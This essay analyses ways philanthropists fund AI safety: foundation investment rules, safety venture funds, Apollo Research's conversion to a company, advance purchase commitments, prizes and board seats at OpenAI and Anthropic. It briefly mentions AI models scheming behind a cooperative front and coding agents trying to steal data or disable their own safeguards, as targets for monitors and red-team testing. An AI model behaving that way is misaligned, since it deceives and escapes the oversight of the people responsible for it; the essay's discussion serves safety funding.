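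A foundation can also invest from its endowment, the savings that pay for its future grants. It may aim for a profit, but the investment does not count towards the payout. Its managers must act with ordinary business care and prudence, though the IRS's *Notice 2015-62* lets them accept a lower expected return if the investment furthers the foundation's purposes. The Ford Foundation cited this notice when it set aside $1 billion of its endowment for such investments over ten years, according to an article on philanthropic companies in the Stanford Social Innovation Review.

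The law calls an investment jeopardising if a foundation's managers make it so carelessly that they endanger the foundation's work. The IRS charges the foundation 10% of the amount invested for each year, and another 25% if the foundation does not withdraw in time. On a $5 million investment, that is $500,000 a year and then $1.25 million. According to the IRS's *Private foundation*, the agency judges an investment by the circumstances when the foundation made it and considers the whole portfolio. A foundation can therefore lose a small stake in a risky start-up without owing a penalty, but it could owe one if it put half its endowment into that start-up.

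Foundations also generally may not own more than 20% of a company's voting shares, unless the holding is programme-related. None of these rules apply to a donor who uses a limited liability company. Laurene Powell Jobs's Emerson Collective, for example, often leads funding rounds and sometimes buys a majority of a company. The owner of a limited liability company can also take the money back, which the founder of a charity cannot do. Donors who want fund managers to choose young companies for them can invest through a venture fund.

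### Would the company have got the money anyway?

In the Stanford Social Innovation Review in 2013, Paul Brest and Kelly Born proposed a test for socially motivated investors. The company must do good that would not otherwise happen, and the investor must increase that good by supplying more or cheaper capital than the company would have had without them. Someone who buys shares in a large listed company usually fails the test, because the money goes to the previous shareholder and hardly affects the company.

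An investor who accepts a below-market return will usually provide capital the company wouldn't otherwise have raised, as long as the company can use more. This is harder for an investor who wants the full market return, who must have spotted something others missed, perhaps because they didn't understand the technology or thought the deal too small. AI safety companies may have been easy for ordinary investors to overlook in 2022, but that is much less likely now that Goodfire has raised $150 million in a single round.

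Brest and Born treat the return an investor gives up as a grant. Suppose a funder puts $1 million into a testing company for five years and expects it to grow by 4% a year, while investors normally demand 12% for similar risk. The funder expects to get back $1,217,000 ($1 million × 1.04⁵). Discounted at 12% a year, that is worth $690,000 today ($1,217,000 ÷ 1.12⁵), so the funder has in effect made a grant of $310,000.

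| Expected return a year | Expected value after five years | Worth today, at 12% | Equivalent grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | $1,762,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| 8% | $1,469,000 | $834,000 | $166,000 |
| 4% | $1,217,000 | $690,000 | $310,000 |
| 0% | $1,000,000 | $567,000 | $433,000 |

The size of the equivalent grant depends heavily on the assumption that investors would demand a 12% return. If they would demand 20%, an investment returning 4% is equivalent to a grant of $511,000. Nobody knows the right rate for a start-up whose product still has few customers, so a funder can easily persuade itself that it is giving up nothing.

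Suppose the company does 20 points of good with the money, and no ordinary investor would have accepted 4%. The funder then pays $15,500 per point. If the company could offer the full 12%, there might be a 95% chance that ordinary investors would have supplied the money anyway, so the funder would add only one point on average. The funder would give up no return, but if its staff spent $50,000 worth of time finding and checking the company, that point would cost $50,000. An investment that earns the full return can therefore cost a philanthropy more per point of good than one that earns less.

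Investors can help with more than capital. The Packard Foundation put $1 million into EcoTrust, a forestry firm, and later lent it $10 million at low interest, to show ordinary investors that sustainable forestry could be profitable. Sterling Speirn, replying to Brest and Born in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, argued that investors can help build a field over time even when a single deal fails the strict test. He is probably right, but almost any investment will pass the test if the funder can count unmeasured effects on the whole field.

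### Funds that invest in AI safety

A handful of funds specialise in this area or include it among their interests.

| Fund | Who is behind it | What it looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Juniper Ventures | Venture investors | Companies that test, secure and monitor AI |
| Safe AI Fund | Geoff Ralston, a former president of Y Combinator | Young companies in safety, security and responsible use of AI |
| Macroscopic Ventures | A Swiss nonprofit founded in 2019 | Work against misuse of AI, and on AI welfare and cooperation between AI systems; it also makes grants |
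| Metaplanet | Jaan Tallinn | Technology with long-run benefits; it also makes grants to projects that don't suit an investor |
| Lionheart Ventures | Venture investors | Careful development of powerful technologies |
| Mozilla Ventures | Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser | Young companies that fit Mozilla's mission |

These funds publish little about their size. Mozilla Ventures started in 2022 with a pledge of $35 million to cover all its interests, including AI. Juniper has raised a second fund. One of its investors is the venture arm of DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment and so has a business interest in standards for AI. The fund's first investments included Apollo Research and Alien Labs. MATS's *Juniper Ventures* invites would-be founders to join a group of companies that includes Goodfire and the AI Underwriting Company, and lists areas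 ranging from security and audits to interpretability.

The Safe AI Fund has been more open about its terms. McKay reports in *Former YC President, Geoff Ralston, Launches Fund for "Safe AI" Startups* that the fund pays each company $100,000 for a right to shares later, with a valuation cap of $10 million. When the company next sells shares at a fixed price, the fund's money converts to shares at the new investors' valuation or $10 million, whichever is lower. If the new investors value the company at $40 million, the fund still gets about 1% of it, worth about $400,000. If they value it at $5 million, the fund gets about 2%.

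Ralston would not say how big the fund is or who backs it, so outsiders cannot judge whether its investors are giving up any return. He calls the fund "a bet on a future that is both accelerated and aligned". That suggests he does not see faster AI progress as a drawback, so a donor who does may want to ask him about this before investing.

### Apollo Research becomes a company

Apollo Research started in 2023 and relied on grants from Open Philanthropy and others. It looks for signs that AI models are scheming, which means pursuing hidden goals while appearing to cooperate. In January 2026, it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation (Apollo Research, 2026). It expected AI companies to want more testing than a nonprofit could supply, and it planned to sell tools that monitor AI agents, beginning with agents that write code. A separate research team would continue, still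 partly funded by philanthropy.

Until then Apollo had operated under a fiscal sponsor, a charity that lends its legal status to smaller projects. Because a charity may not give its property to private owners, the new company hired a firm to value the intellectual property it wanted and bought it from the nonprofit at that price. The announcement does not disclose the amount. The nonprofit will spend what it has left on its original mission, perhaps on helping other groups evaluate AI.

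Donors probably paid for some of the knowledge behind the new products. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists Apollo among 11 recipients of more than $5 million in grants. Apollo's grant is for work on monitors that detect scheming in AI agents. A grant gives donors no shares, so these donors will not profit if the monitoring business does well.

A donor can negotiate for a share of the proceeds. From about 2000 the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation put roughly $150 million into drug development at a company that later became part of Vertex, in return for royalties. In 2014 it sold those royalties for $3.3 billion, which it could spend on more research. But Vertex charged around $300,000 a year for the first drug, and some doctors objected that a patients' charity now profited from the high price. A safety funder with royalties from a monitoring tool would have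 a similar reason to want the tool's price to be high.

Juniper, Macroscopic and the Safe AI Fund all invested in Apollo, but investors offered the company more money than it wanted to take. By Brest and Born's test, the three probably added little capital, because others would have taken their places. They may still have affected the terms. Apollo reserves the third seat on its board, and the sixth once the board is that large, for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission first. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress, holds the first of these seats. A purely commercial investor might have resisted this, although one director out of three, or two out of six, cannot outvote the rest.

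Apollo Research has continued its research and policy work since then. In September 2026 it argued that outside evaluators need the same access as a developer's employees, because tests on finished models could not have caught the problem that led to the Hugging Face breach. This is a good argument, but Apollo could also sell the service it recommends.

Luthien, a much smaller safety group, made the same change shortly afterwards. It had joined Seldon's accelerator, which accepts only companies, and was still waiting for the tax agency to approve its charitable status. It could get advice and contacts as a company sooner than it could get tax-deductible gifts as a nonprofit, so its choice of legal form depended partly on who was offering help at the time.

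### EleutherAI refuses

Volunteers started EleutherAI to build an openly available alternative to GPT-3 after OpenAI did not release that model's code, and it became a nonprofit in 2023. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025) reports that EleutherAI's head, Stella Biderman, turned down a prominent venture capitalist who offered to raise $100 million for the group if it gave up its charitable status, though its budget was under $3 million a year.

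She wants there to be experts who understand AI development but have no financial interest in its commercial success. Her decision has drawbacks, since AI companies have hired away some of her employees at three or four times their pay, and EleutherAI no longer tries to build the largest open models. It studies how AI systems make decisions, maintains software and datasets that other researchers use for free, and advises on policy. It is not wholly independent of the industry, because it has taken money from two AI companies, Hugging Face and Stability AI, as well as from foundations.

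Both organisations may have chosen well. Apollo can charge for its monitors because they are useful to the customer who installs them, whereas EleutherAI's datasets are useful because everybody can have them, so charging would defeat the purpose. A company that had taken $100 million would also have needed a product that could repay investors many times that sum, and in AI that would very likely have been a bigger model.

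OpenAI's history has made things harder for groups like EleutherAI. Biderman says foundations ask her how they can know that she won't turn a charity into a business, as OpenAI did. Apollo dealt with this by telling its funders from 2023 that it might convert. A funder that would object can say so in the grant agreement, or ask for its money back if the recipient changes its legal form.

### Keeping a company to its purpose

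A charity's conversion into a company can succeed financially and still go wrong, as happened in microfinance. Compartamos, a Mexican lender to poor women, began as a charity supported by grants and subsidised loans. It became a company, and in 2007 it sold shares to the public. Investors wanted far more shares than were on offer. By then Compartamos was charging borrowers more than 80% a year in interest. Its defenders said high profits had let it reach many more borrowers.

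Luthien tries to guard against drift from its mission by giving its founders' shares seven votes each and all other shares one. The founders therefore keep a majority of votes as long as they own more than an eighth of the company. This protects the mission from investors but not from the founders themselves. The charter also allows an outside guardian of the mission to choose a director, but Luthien has postponed the appointment without setting a date.

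The law on public benefit corporations gives funders little help in holding a company to its stated purpose. In Delaware, where most such companies register, only shareholders who together own at least 2% of a company can sue its directors for neglecting that purpose, so the Safe AI Fund's usual 1% stake would not be enough by itself.

A safety company can also do harm while keeping to its purpose. Suppose a monitor halves the damage each AI agent causes, and customers who now feel safe use three times as many agents. Total damage then rises by 50%. The customers presumably gain from the extra agents, but the funder bought shares to reduce damage. As with Goodfire's tools, the effect depends on what customers want the product for.

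### When developers pay their own evaluators

A company that sells tests to AI developers has a more direct conflict of interest. If it reports a serious problem, the developer can hire a more lenient tester next time. Credit rating agencies had the same conflict before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own mortgage securities.

The best evidence on how to fix this conflict of interest comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there chose and paid their own auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. In a two-year experiment, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some of the factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory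 met the standard, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

A philanthropy could run a similar pool for AI. Developers would pay into it, the philanthropy would choose the evaluator for each model, and a second team would repeat some of the tests. The evaluators could still be companies, whose pay and scale attract funders. But the law required Gujarat's factories to get an audit, whereas most AI developers can decline one or refuse access to their models. They would have little reason to join unless the law, an insurer or their customers required it.

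### Paying on delivery

A funder that invests in a company pays before it knows whether the product will work, but it could instead promise to pay only if the product works. Suppose a safety tool costs $20 million to develop and has a 40% chance of working. With a grant, the funder pays $20 million and has a 60% chance of getting nothing. If it instead promises $50 million for a working tool, the developer's average payment is $20 million (0.4 × $50 million), just enough to cover the cost of development. The funder spends the same amount on average, but the developer bears the risk. This suits a funder that cannot tell good developers from bad ones, because developers who know their chances are poor will stay away. However, a talented researcher with no savings or investors could not fund the development.

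An advance market commitment is a binding promise of this kind that also fixes a price and a quality standard. The best-known example concerns a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. Drug companies had little reason to build factories to supply poor countries, which could pay only a fraction of the US price of roughly $100 per dose. In 2009 Italy, Britain, Canada, Russia, Norway and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion, including $50 million from the foundation.

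A company that promised 30 million doses a year for ten years, or 15% of the annual target of 200 million, could draw 15% of the fund, or $225 million. It sold each dose for no more than $3.50 to Gavi, an international vaccine alliance, and the countries using the vaccine. The fund added $3.50 per dose until the $225 million ran out, after about 64 million doses. The company had to supply the other 236 million at the lower price. In total, it could earn up to $1.275 billion, an average of $4.25 per dose. Poor countries knew that the price would not jump once the subsidy ended.

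GlaxoSmithKline and Pfizer joined the scheme in 2010, and the Serum Institute of India followed in 2020 with a vaccine priced at about $2 a dose. The economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder, two of whom had helped design the scheme, reported in 2020 that it had helped immunise more than 150 million children and save an estimated 700,000 lives.

It is less certain how much of this would have happened without the promise. GlaxoSmithKline and Pfizer had already developed their vaccines for rich countries, so the money mainly paid for factories and a lower price, and critics thought the two companies had received too much. The economists reply that poor countries adopted this vaccine faster than the one against rotavirus, which had no such commitment. Serum's vaccine was new, but Gates Foundation grants also helped pay for its development.

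### Buying an AI safety tool in advance

Pathways AI's *Thoughts on the OpenAI Foundation* suggests that the OpenAI Foundation could use such commitments to attract investors to products from AI-driven research. Chen goes further in a reply to Stewart, proposing that big funders such as Coefficient mostly judge and pay for results, while many smaller investors fund the new organisations until they produce those results.

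For an AI safety tool, the hard part is writing the contract. Doctors can count cases of pneumonia, but people disagree about what would make an AI system safe. A funder would do better to buy something narrow, such as a monitor that catches coding agents when they try to steal data or switch off their own safeguards. The terms might look like this:

| What the contract must settle | An invented example |
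|---|---|
| Pass mark | It catches 95% of attempts and raises at most one false alarm per 100,000 harmless actions |
| Who tests it | An independent laboratory with secret test cases and a team that tries to fool the monitor |
| Which AI models | The newest models from three developers, with a fresh test every six months |
| Who gets the subsidy | The first 100 hospitals, utilities and local governments to buy it |
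| Price | The buyer pays $50,000 a year and the funder adds $200,000 in the first year |
| Later price | No more than $50,000 a year for five years |
| Security of payment | The funder puts $20 million in an account it cannot draw on |
| Deadline | The offer ends after three years |

The limit on false alarms matters as much as the 95%. Suppose a customer's agents take a million harmless actions a day and make ten attempts at theft or sabotage. A monitor that wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless actions will raise 1,000 false alarms a day alongside nine or ten real ones, and the staff will soon ignore it. If it wrongly flags only one in 100,000, the staff will get about ten false alarms a day and can check every alarm.

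Buyers should pay part of the price. A tool might pass the laboratory's test but still be too slow or awkward to use, and a hospital that has to spend $50,000 will probably notice these problems. There is little reason to subsidise frontier developers, which can afford the full price.

The fast pace of AI makes long commitments difficult. A vaccine that worked in 2010 still worked well in 2020, while a monitor that catches today's agents may miss next year's. Repeated tests protect the funder but make the developer's income less certain, so the developer will want a higher price. Purchase promises are therefore less suited to most software than to products whose standard will not change much, such as secure hardware for AI chips or protective equipment against pandemics.

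A funder can also promise to cover losses. If it guarantees a $10 million loan and the borrower has a 10% chance of defaulting on all of it, the expected cost is $1 million. The guarantee can count as a programme-related investment. Pathways AI proposes a large guarantee of this kind, with the OpenAI Foundation backing insurers against losses from rogue agents and AI-enabled attacks. Nearly all of the foundation's wealth is in OpenAI shares, which could lose much of their value in the same disaster that led to many claims. An insurer should therefore want the guarantee to be backed by some other asset.

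### What prizes have bought

A funder can offer a prize without setting a price per unit, and can award it for an idea as well as a product. Prizes therefore suit questions that are too open-ended to specify in a contract. Several AI safety prizes have run long enough to show results.

| Prize | Money offered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eliciting latent knowledge, Alignment Research Center, 2022 | $5,000 to $50,000 per idea | 197 proposals; $274,000 paid for 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions |
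| Inverse Scaling Prize, 2022–2023 | $250,000 | 11 third prizes of $5,000; no first or second prize |
| AI Worldviews Contest, Open Philanthropy, 2023 | $225,000 | Six essays won $25,000 to $50,000 each |
| SafeBench, Center for AI Safety, 2024–2025 | $250,000 | Eight safety tests won $20,000 or $50,000 each |

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, offered prizes for ways to get an AI system to report what it knows even when a false answer would look better to people. Nobody solved the problem, but the center paid for ideas that ruled something out or improved on earlier attempts. In two months it heard from far more people than it could have hired.

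The Inverse Scaling Prize offered $250,000 for tasks at which language models get worse as they get bigger, because such tasks could warn of dangers that grow as AI improves. The organisers judged that no entry was important enough for the larger prizes, so they paid out only $55,000. Researchers at Google then tried the 11 winning tasks on larger models. Performance on six of them fell at first and then recovered as the models grew, while performance on only four still got steadily worse. This made the tasks less useful as warnings, but the finding was still valuable and cost the prize's funders very little.

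One of the two first prizes in Open Philanthropy's contest went to an essay by three economists. It argued that if investors expected AI either to make everyone rich or to kill everyone within about 30 years, people would save less and long-term interest rates would be much higher than they were. The economists had published the essay two months before the contest opened, so the $50,000 prize cannot have prompted them to write it, though an earlier contest may have. In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund had offered up to $1.5 million for similar arguments. The fund collapsed seven weeks later, which shows the risk of working for a prize when the sponsor's money is not secure.

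SafeBench may also have rewarded work that would have been done without it. Its winners included Cybench, a test of hacking ability that AI companies and government institutes now use. The university researchers who built Cybench would probably have done so for the publication alone.

Prizes work best when the organiser can check the answers easily. The US defence research agency DARPA offered $29.5 million over two years for AI systems that find and repair software flaws. It planted flaws for the teams to find, so it knew what they should find. In the August 2025 final, the teams found 54 of 63 planted flaws and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. The winning team got $4 million, and the finalists agreed to release their systems for anyone to use.

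A funder cannot stage a catastrophe to see who prevents it. Paying afterwards for whatever seems to have reduced the risk can also tempt people to gamble. A project with an even chance of doing 10 points of good or 10 points of harm achieves nothing on average. But if a funder pays $1 million for the good result and the founder owes nothing for the bad one, the founder can expect $500,000. Stewart makes a related point about venture capital, where bankruptcy limits an investor's losses but not the harm to everyone else. A funder that pays for results should therefore refuse to reward projects that could have done serious damage, even if they turned out well, and should announce this before anybody starts work.

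## Taking a seat or a stake in an AI developer

A few philanthropists have put money into frontier AI developers to try to get a say in what they build and when they release it, since backing testing companies and offering prizes gives a funder no vote on either. The best-documented attempts are Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI and Jaan Tallinn's investments in DeepMind and Anthropic.

### Open Philanthropy's partnership with OpenAI

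OpenAI was a young nonprofit when it approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy proposed a larger arrangement, in which it would give OpenAI $10 million a year for three years, to spend as OpenAI liked, and Holden Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board. He and one other director would oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work (Open Philanthropy, 2017).

Open Philanthropy thought the money would probably do some good by itself, but wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on" the partnership. It wanted to be close to an organisation outside universities and government that was openly trying to build transformative AI, advancing research and employing top researchers. Relying largely on its technical advisers, it decided that OpenAI and DeepMind best fitted this description. It expected that if transformative AI came within 20 years, OpenAI would have far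 more influence over events than any group that worked only on reducing risk.

Open Philanthropy also found it very hard to plan for events more than ten years away. A research project aimed at one scenario may be useless in another, while a working relationship with a leading lab could help in many. This was partly why it gave OpenAI so much more than its other AI grantees. OpenAI also had other donors, so Open Philanthropy did not have to worry that the lab would depend on it.

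Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, careful study of the policy problems AI might cause, and good basic research. Open Philanthropy also hoped to learn which of its other grants were likely to work, to get to know leading researchers, and to make safety a more respectable career.

Open Philanthropy disclosed that it already had close personal ties to OpenAI. Two of its technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were researchers at OpenAI. Both lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties probably made the partnership easier to set up, but they also meant that Open Philanthropy took advice about which labs mattered from employees of the lab it then funded.

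Open Philanthropy intended to ask later whether the partnership had changed OpenAI's actions or its own thinking, whether OpenAI was still a leading lab, and how far the two still agreed about the risks. It planned an informal review every year and a more thorough one after three years, when it would consider renewing the grant.

### How the seat ended

Mathews and Goldman (2025) report in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* that Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. His relationships with the Amodeis had helped him get the seat. They left OpenAI in late 2020 and founded Anthropic, partly because they thought OpenAI was prioritizing commercial products over safety research. Karnofsky's wife, Daniela Amodei, was then running a competitor to OpenAI, and he reportedly left the board because of this conflict of interest.

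Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, joined OpenAI's board in September 2021 and was one of the directors who removed Sam Altman two years later. She did not represent Open Philanthropy, so the funder had no formal seat after Karnofsky left. He joined Anthropic in January 2025.

Open Philanthropy does not seem to have published the thorough review it planned of its OpenAI grant. It had published a candid review of its grant to the Future of Life Institute, which was about 4% as large. Outsiders therefore have to rely on remarks by people who were involved, most of whom have an interest in how the OpenAI grant is judged.

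### Tallinn in DeepMind and Anthropic

Jaan Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind and sat on its board, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* (2023). He told the Estonian newspaper Äripäev that he tries to invest in AI companies simply so that he can be there and talk to people. His access to DeepMind changed in 2014, when Google bought the company from its original shareholders.

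Tallinn later offered to pay for safety research at OpenAI and met Amodei and others there regularly, but he never put money into the organisation. When he heard that Amodei was leaving to start a company, he contacted him immediately. In 2021 he led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million (Pokk, 2021, *Jaan Tallinn vedas 124 miljoni dollari suurust investeerimisringi*).

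He did not supply all of that money himself, though Rzeczpospolita's *Estoński miliarder przewidział potęgę Anthropic* states that he did. CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo* cites a Forbes estimate that he invested about $60 million in total across the 2021 round and another in 2022. Äripäev's *Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini* (2025) gives Anthropic's value at the time as $623 million, while NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity* gives about $461 million.

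Tallinn told Semafor that he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care". If a company was going to get funding anyway, he preferred that it came from somebody who worried about the risks. But he was uneasy about Anthropic from the start. Although he was glad that a company focused on safety would exist, he called its creation "proliferation" because another competitor could speed up the race.

By April 2023 Tallinn thought the plan had failed. Anthropic and the other labs he had funded had not signed the Future of Life Institute's letter asking for a pause. Jack Clark of Anthropic said the company had a policy of not signing petitions. Tallinn complained that people in the industry were concerned in private but avoided doing anything that would address the problem. He still considered Anthropic much more careful than the other labs he had seen, but he was not sure anybody should be building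 such systems.

In April 2026 he told the physicist Steve Hsu that he could not make a company do something it did not want to do. He said Anthropic's board had grown with the company, so each stakeholder had less of a voice, and decisions had become so fast that they were hard to follow for anyone who did not live nearby. He was shifting most of his own effort towards building public demand for regulation.

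He also said that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind had once hoped to avoid a race by building a comfortable lead, then stopping at some point to make DeepMind's systems safer. Tallinn said this plan stopped working once OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI existed. He had helped to fund both DeepMind and one of those competitors. Each investment might look reasonable on its own, but an investor who backs several careful developers also funds competition between them.

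### The Moskovitz and FTX shares

Dustin Moskovitz also invested in the 2021 round. NDTV Profit writes that he did so through Open Philanthropy, but Anthropic's announcement listed him by name. Other investors included Eric Schmidt and the Swiss nonprofit now called Macroscopic Ventures.

Moskovitz reportedly moved about $500 million in Anthropic shares to a nonprofit vehicle in 2025. Longterm Wiki, a less reliable source than the news reports, describes these shares as only part of his holding, in which case he could still profit personally from the rest. If the $500 million was based on Anthropic's September 2025 valuation of $183 billion, the transferred shares were worth at most about $4 billion when the company went public at around $1.5 trillion, and probably less, because Anthropic had issued new shares in between.

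The largest early stake belonged to FTX, whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had promised to give away most of his fortune. FTX supplied $500 million of the $580 million that Anthropic raised in 2022 and received non-voting shares. When FTX collapsed, the shares went to its bankruptcy estate. The $884 million sale that Mathews and Goldman report covered only the first batch. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic’s $81 Billion IPO Is the Biggest Ever* puts the total from all sales at about $1.3 billion and the value of the same shares when Anthropic went public at roughly $37 billion.

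The proceeds went to repay FTX's customers, whose money Bankman-Fried had misused. Charities got nothing from the investment, though it was the most valuable any donor in this community had made. Anthropic had already used the $500 million to grow.

### What directors, observers and shareholders can do

A director has more formal power than an observer or a small shareholder. The table shows the usual arrangement in American companies, though a company's own documents can change much of it.

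| Position | What the holder can do | How the holder can lose influence |
|---|---|---|
| Director | Vote on hiring and firing the chief executive, on budgets and on major deals; inspect the company's records | Shareholders can remove them; the board can add seats; a conflict of interest can keep them out of a decision |
| Board observer | Attend meetings, read board papers and speak, but not vote | The company can ask them to leave for sensitive items; their contract may end when they sell shares or the company goes public |
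| Minority shareholder | Vote on directors and mergers; request some records; sue in some cases; sell | New shares shrink their percentage; other shares may carry more votes |

A director owes loyalty to the organization, even if an investor or funder proposed them. Karnofsky could argue for safety at OpenAI, but he could not simply vote as Open Philanthropy told him to or pass on whatever he heard. The conflict between the two loyalties was milder at a nonprofit, where directors serve a charitable purpose, than it would have been at a company whose shareholders wanted profits.

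Tallinn turned down a seat on Anthropic's board. He told Hsu that it would have created a conflict of interest and interfered with his work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against much of what Anthropic does. Instead he argued for Luke Muehlhauser, whom he trusted to represent his worries. Muehlhauser, who already worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board and left it in 2024. For a time, someone from the field's largest safety funder helped govern Anthropic, while the same funder might also support the company's competitors and critics.

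An observer gets most of the information a director gets and has fewer duties. The position suits a funder that mainly wants early warning, but it is easy to lose. Microsoft, which had invested billions in OpenAI, became a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board after Altman's return in late 2023. It gave up the position in July 2024, when competition authorities were looking into the companies' relationship. Hsu, citing an answer from an AI system, suggested to Tallinn that Tallinn had a permanent observer's seat at Anthropic, but Tallinn did not confirm it.

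Small shareholders usually lose influence gradually. Suppose an investor owns 10% of a developer, which then raises money eight times. If the new shares make up 15% of the company each time, the investor ends up with 2.7% (10% × 0.85⁸). Early investors can negotiate a right to buy enough new shares to keep their percentage, but using it becomes extremely expensive. Anthropic has raised $141 billion in total, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's reading of its listing documents (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Its entire 2021 funding round was less than a thousandth of that.

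Forbes estimates that Tallinn now owns 1.15% of Anthropic. His vote matters even less than a stake of that size normally would. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* explains that a single special share gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters, enough to outvote all other shareholders combined.

Going public did give Tallinn one new power, the right to sue the directors over the company's public purpose. Shareholders in a public benefit corporation usually need 2% of the shares to do this, but in a listed company $2 million of shares is enough. Tallinn's stake is worth well over that, though a court would probably give the directors a lot of freedom in how they balance safety against profit.

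### The benefits and costs as a sum

A funder that wants a seat or a stake can weigh the influence it would gain and the profits it could give away against the drawbacks of speeding up AI development and endorsing the company. The balance depends on *s*, the share of the money that others would have supplied anyway, which ranges from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

Influence comes from two sources. Some of it comes from trust, because people at the company may listen to a knowledgeable director whether or not they need the money. Call this T. The rest is leverage, L, which the funder has only to the extent that the company would struggle to replace it. Let R be the good that the funder can do with profits, beyond what an ordinary investment would have allowed. A is the harm from acceleration if nobody else would have paid, and E is the harm from endorsement and lost independence. The value of the deal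 is then:

T + L(1 − *s*) + R − A(1 − *s*) − E

Leverage and acceleration both shrink as *s* rises, and the sum can be rearranged as T + R − E + (L − A)(1 − *s*). A funder that expects acceleration to do more harm than leverage does good should hope that its money was easy to replace, but it then has to rely on trust for its influence.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that trust adds 3 points, leverage adds 6, acceleration subtracts 10 and endorsement subtracts 2. An investment produces profits worth 4 points, while a grant produces none.

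| Share others would have supplied | Seat in return for a grant | Same influence with shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −3 | 1 |
| 50% | −1 | 3 |
| 75% | 0 | 4 |
| 100% | 1 | 5 |

If endorsement subtracts 4 points instead of 2, the grant does harm in every row. A funder that says "they would have got the money anyway" therefore addresses only one of the harms.

The formula leaves out what the displaced investors do with their money. Suppose $60 million from Tallinn displaced $54 million that ordinary investors would have put into Anthropic, and they put a third of that into other AI developers. Anthropic would gain only $6 million, but its rivals would gain $18 million. Tallinn's investment would then have added $24 million to AI development, even though other investors would have supplied 90% of the $60 million without him.

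Even people who accept the same estimates can disagree about whether the good outweighs the harm. In an online debate about the OpenAI grant, a supporter and a critic weighed faster AI progress against more focus on alignment, though neither could measure either effect. The supporter said he would gladly accept 0.001% faster progress overall if OpenAI became 5% more focused on alignment. The critic replied that a 0.1% speed-up might already do more harm than the extra focus did good, though he was very unsure.

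### Returns that can pay for safety work

For Tallinn, R has turned out to be enormous. Forbes valued his shares at $15.6 billion when Anthropic went public, about 260 times what he had invested. At the record price in early December, they would have been worth about $23 billion. Giving away 5% of the lower figure each year would amount to $780 million, not far below what Coefficient expected to spend on AI in 2026.

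These profits do not show that he made the right decision in 2021. NDTV Profit, citing CNBC, reports that he did not expect to make money from Anthropic. If so, he must have thought then that the influence alone was worth the risk of acceleration, but he now describes his influence as small.

Tallinn has since defended a general policy of investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He argues that his giving rises with his wealth, and that the world needs his giving more if AI advances quickly. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely, and a safety donor's dollar does three times as much good if progress is fast. An ordinary investment pays $100 million either way, while an AI investment pays $180 million if progress is fast and nothing if it is slow. The AI investment pays less on average ($90 million). But if $1 million does one unit of good when progress is slow, the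 AI investment does 270 units of good on average (0.5 × 180 × 3), compared with 200 for the ordinary one (0.5 × 100 × 3 + 0.5 × 100 × 1).

This is a good reason to own some AI shares, but not necessarily shares bought directly from a young developer. A donor could instead buy shares in a large listed company such as Nvidia from another shareholder. That would provide some of the same protection while hardly accelerating AI development, and it would involve no special endorsement of the company and no board seat. The donor would give up the chance of multiplying the money 260 times, a real cost, though hardly anyone could have counted on that return in 2021.

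A donor also has to be able to sell a stake while the money can still be useful. Tallinn's grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund rose from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024, while Anthropic's value grew much faster. He has said that he could not easily turn his assets into cash, and that about half of his giving is not in those totals. CzechCrunch reports that he still could not sell his Anthropic shares after the listing. The delay matters to Tallinn, who told Hsu that powerful AI was probably years away, not decades.

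### Did OpenAI need the $30 million?

Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for the grant to OpenAI, has publicly answered the grant's critics. He sees effectively no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start without the money. He thinks it would most likely have had to look for investors before 2019, and so would have created its for-profit company sooner, though the original donors might have given more instead. He hopes the grant slowed AI down and doubts that it sped anything up.

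The critics asked why OpenAI would give up a board seat if it had easier ways to raise money. Moskovitz replied that young organisations routinely give seats to major backers, so OpenAI was giving up little. He recalls that Altman was inviting Open Philanthropy to take part and would not have minded if it had declined.

If he is right, Open Philanthropy had very little leverage, and Karnofsky had to persuade people through trust and good arguments. He already had some trust because he lived with two OpenAI researchers, so it is unclear how much more the $30 million bought.

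A funder with little leverage can still gain lasting power if it secures a formal right early, because a board seat that is easy to get at first can become valuable later. In 2017, a vote on its small nonprofit board probably seemed unimportant to OpenAI. By 2023, OpenAI was one of the most important companies in the world, and a handful of board members could dismiss its chief executive. Karnofsky did not hold his seat long enough to test this.

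Some critics accept that OpenAI would have survived but argue that a delay could still have mattered. One compares its research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing an impressive model. A lab with $100 million has a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and a lab with $130 million has a 73% chance. A lab that had not yet succeeded might raise less from investors, or abandon an expensive approach one experiment before it would have worked.

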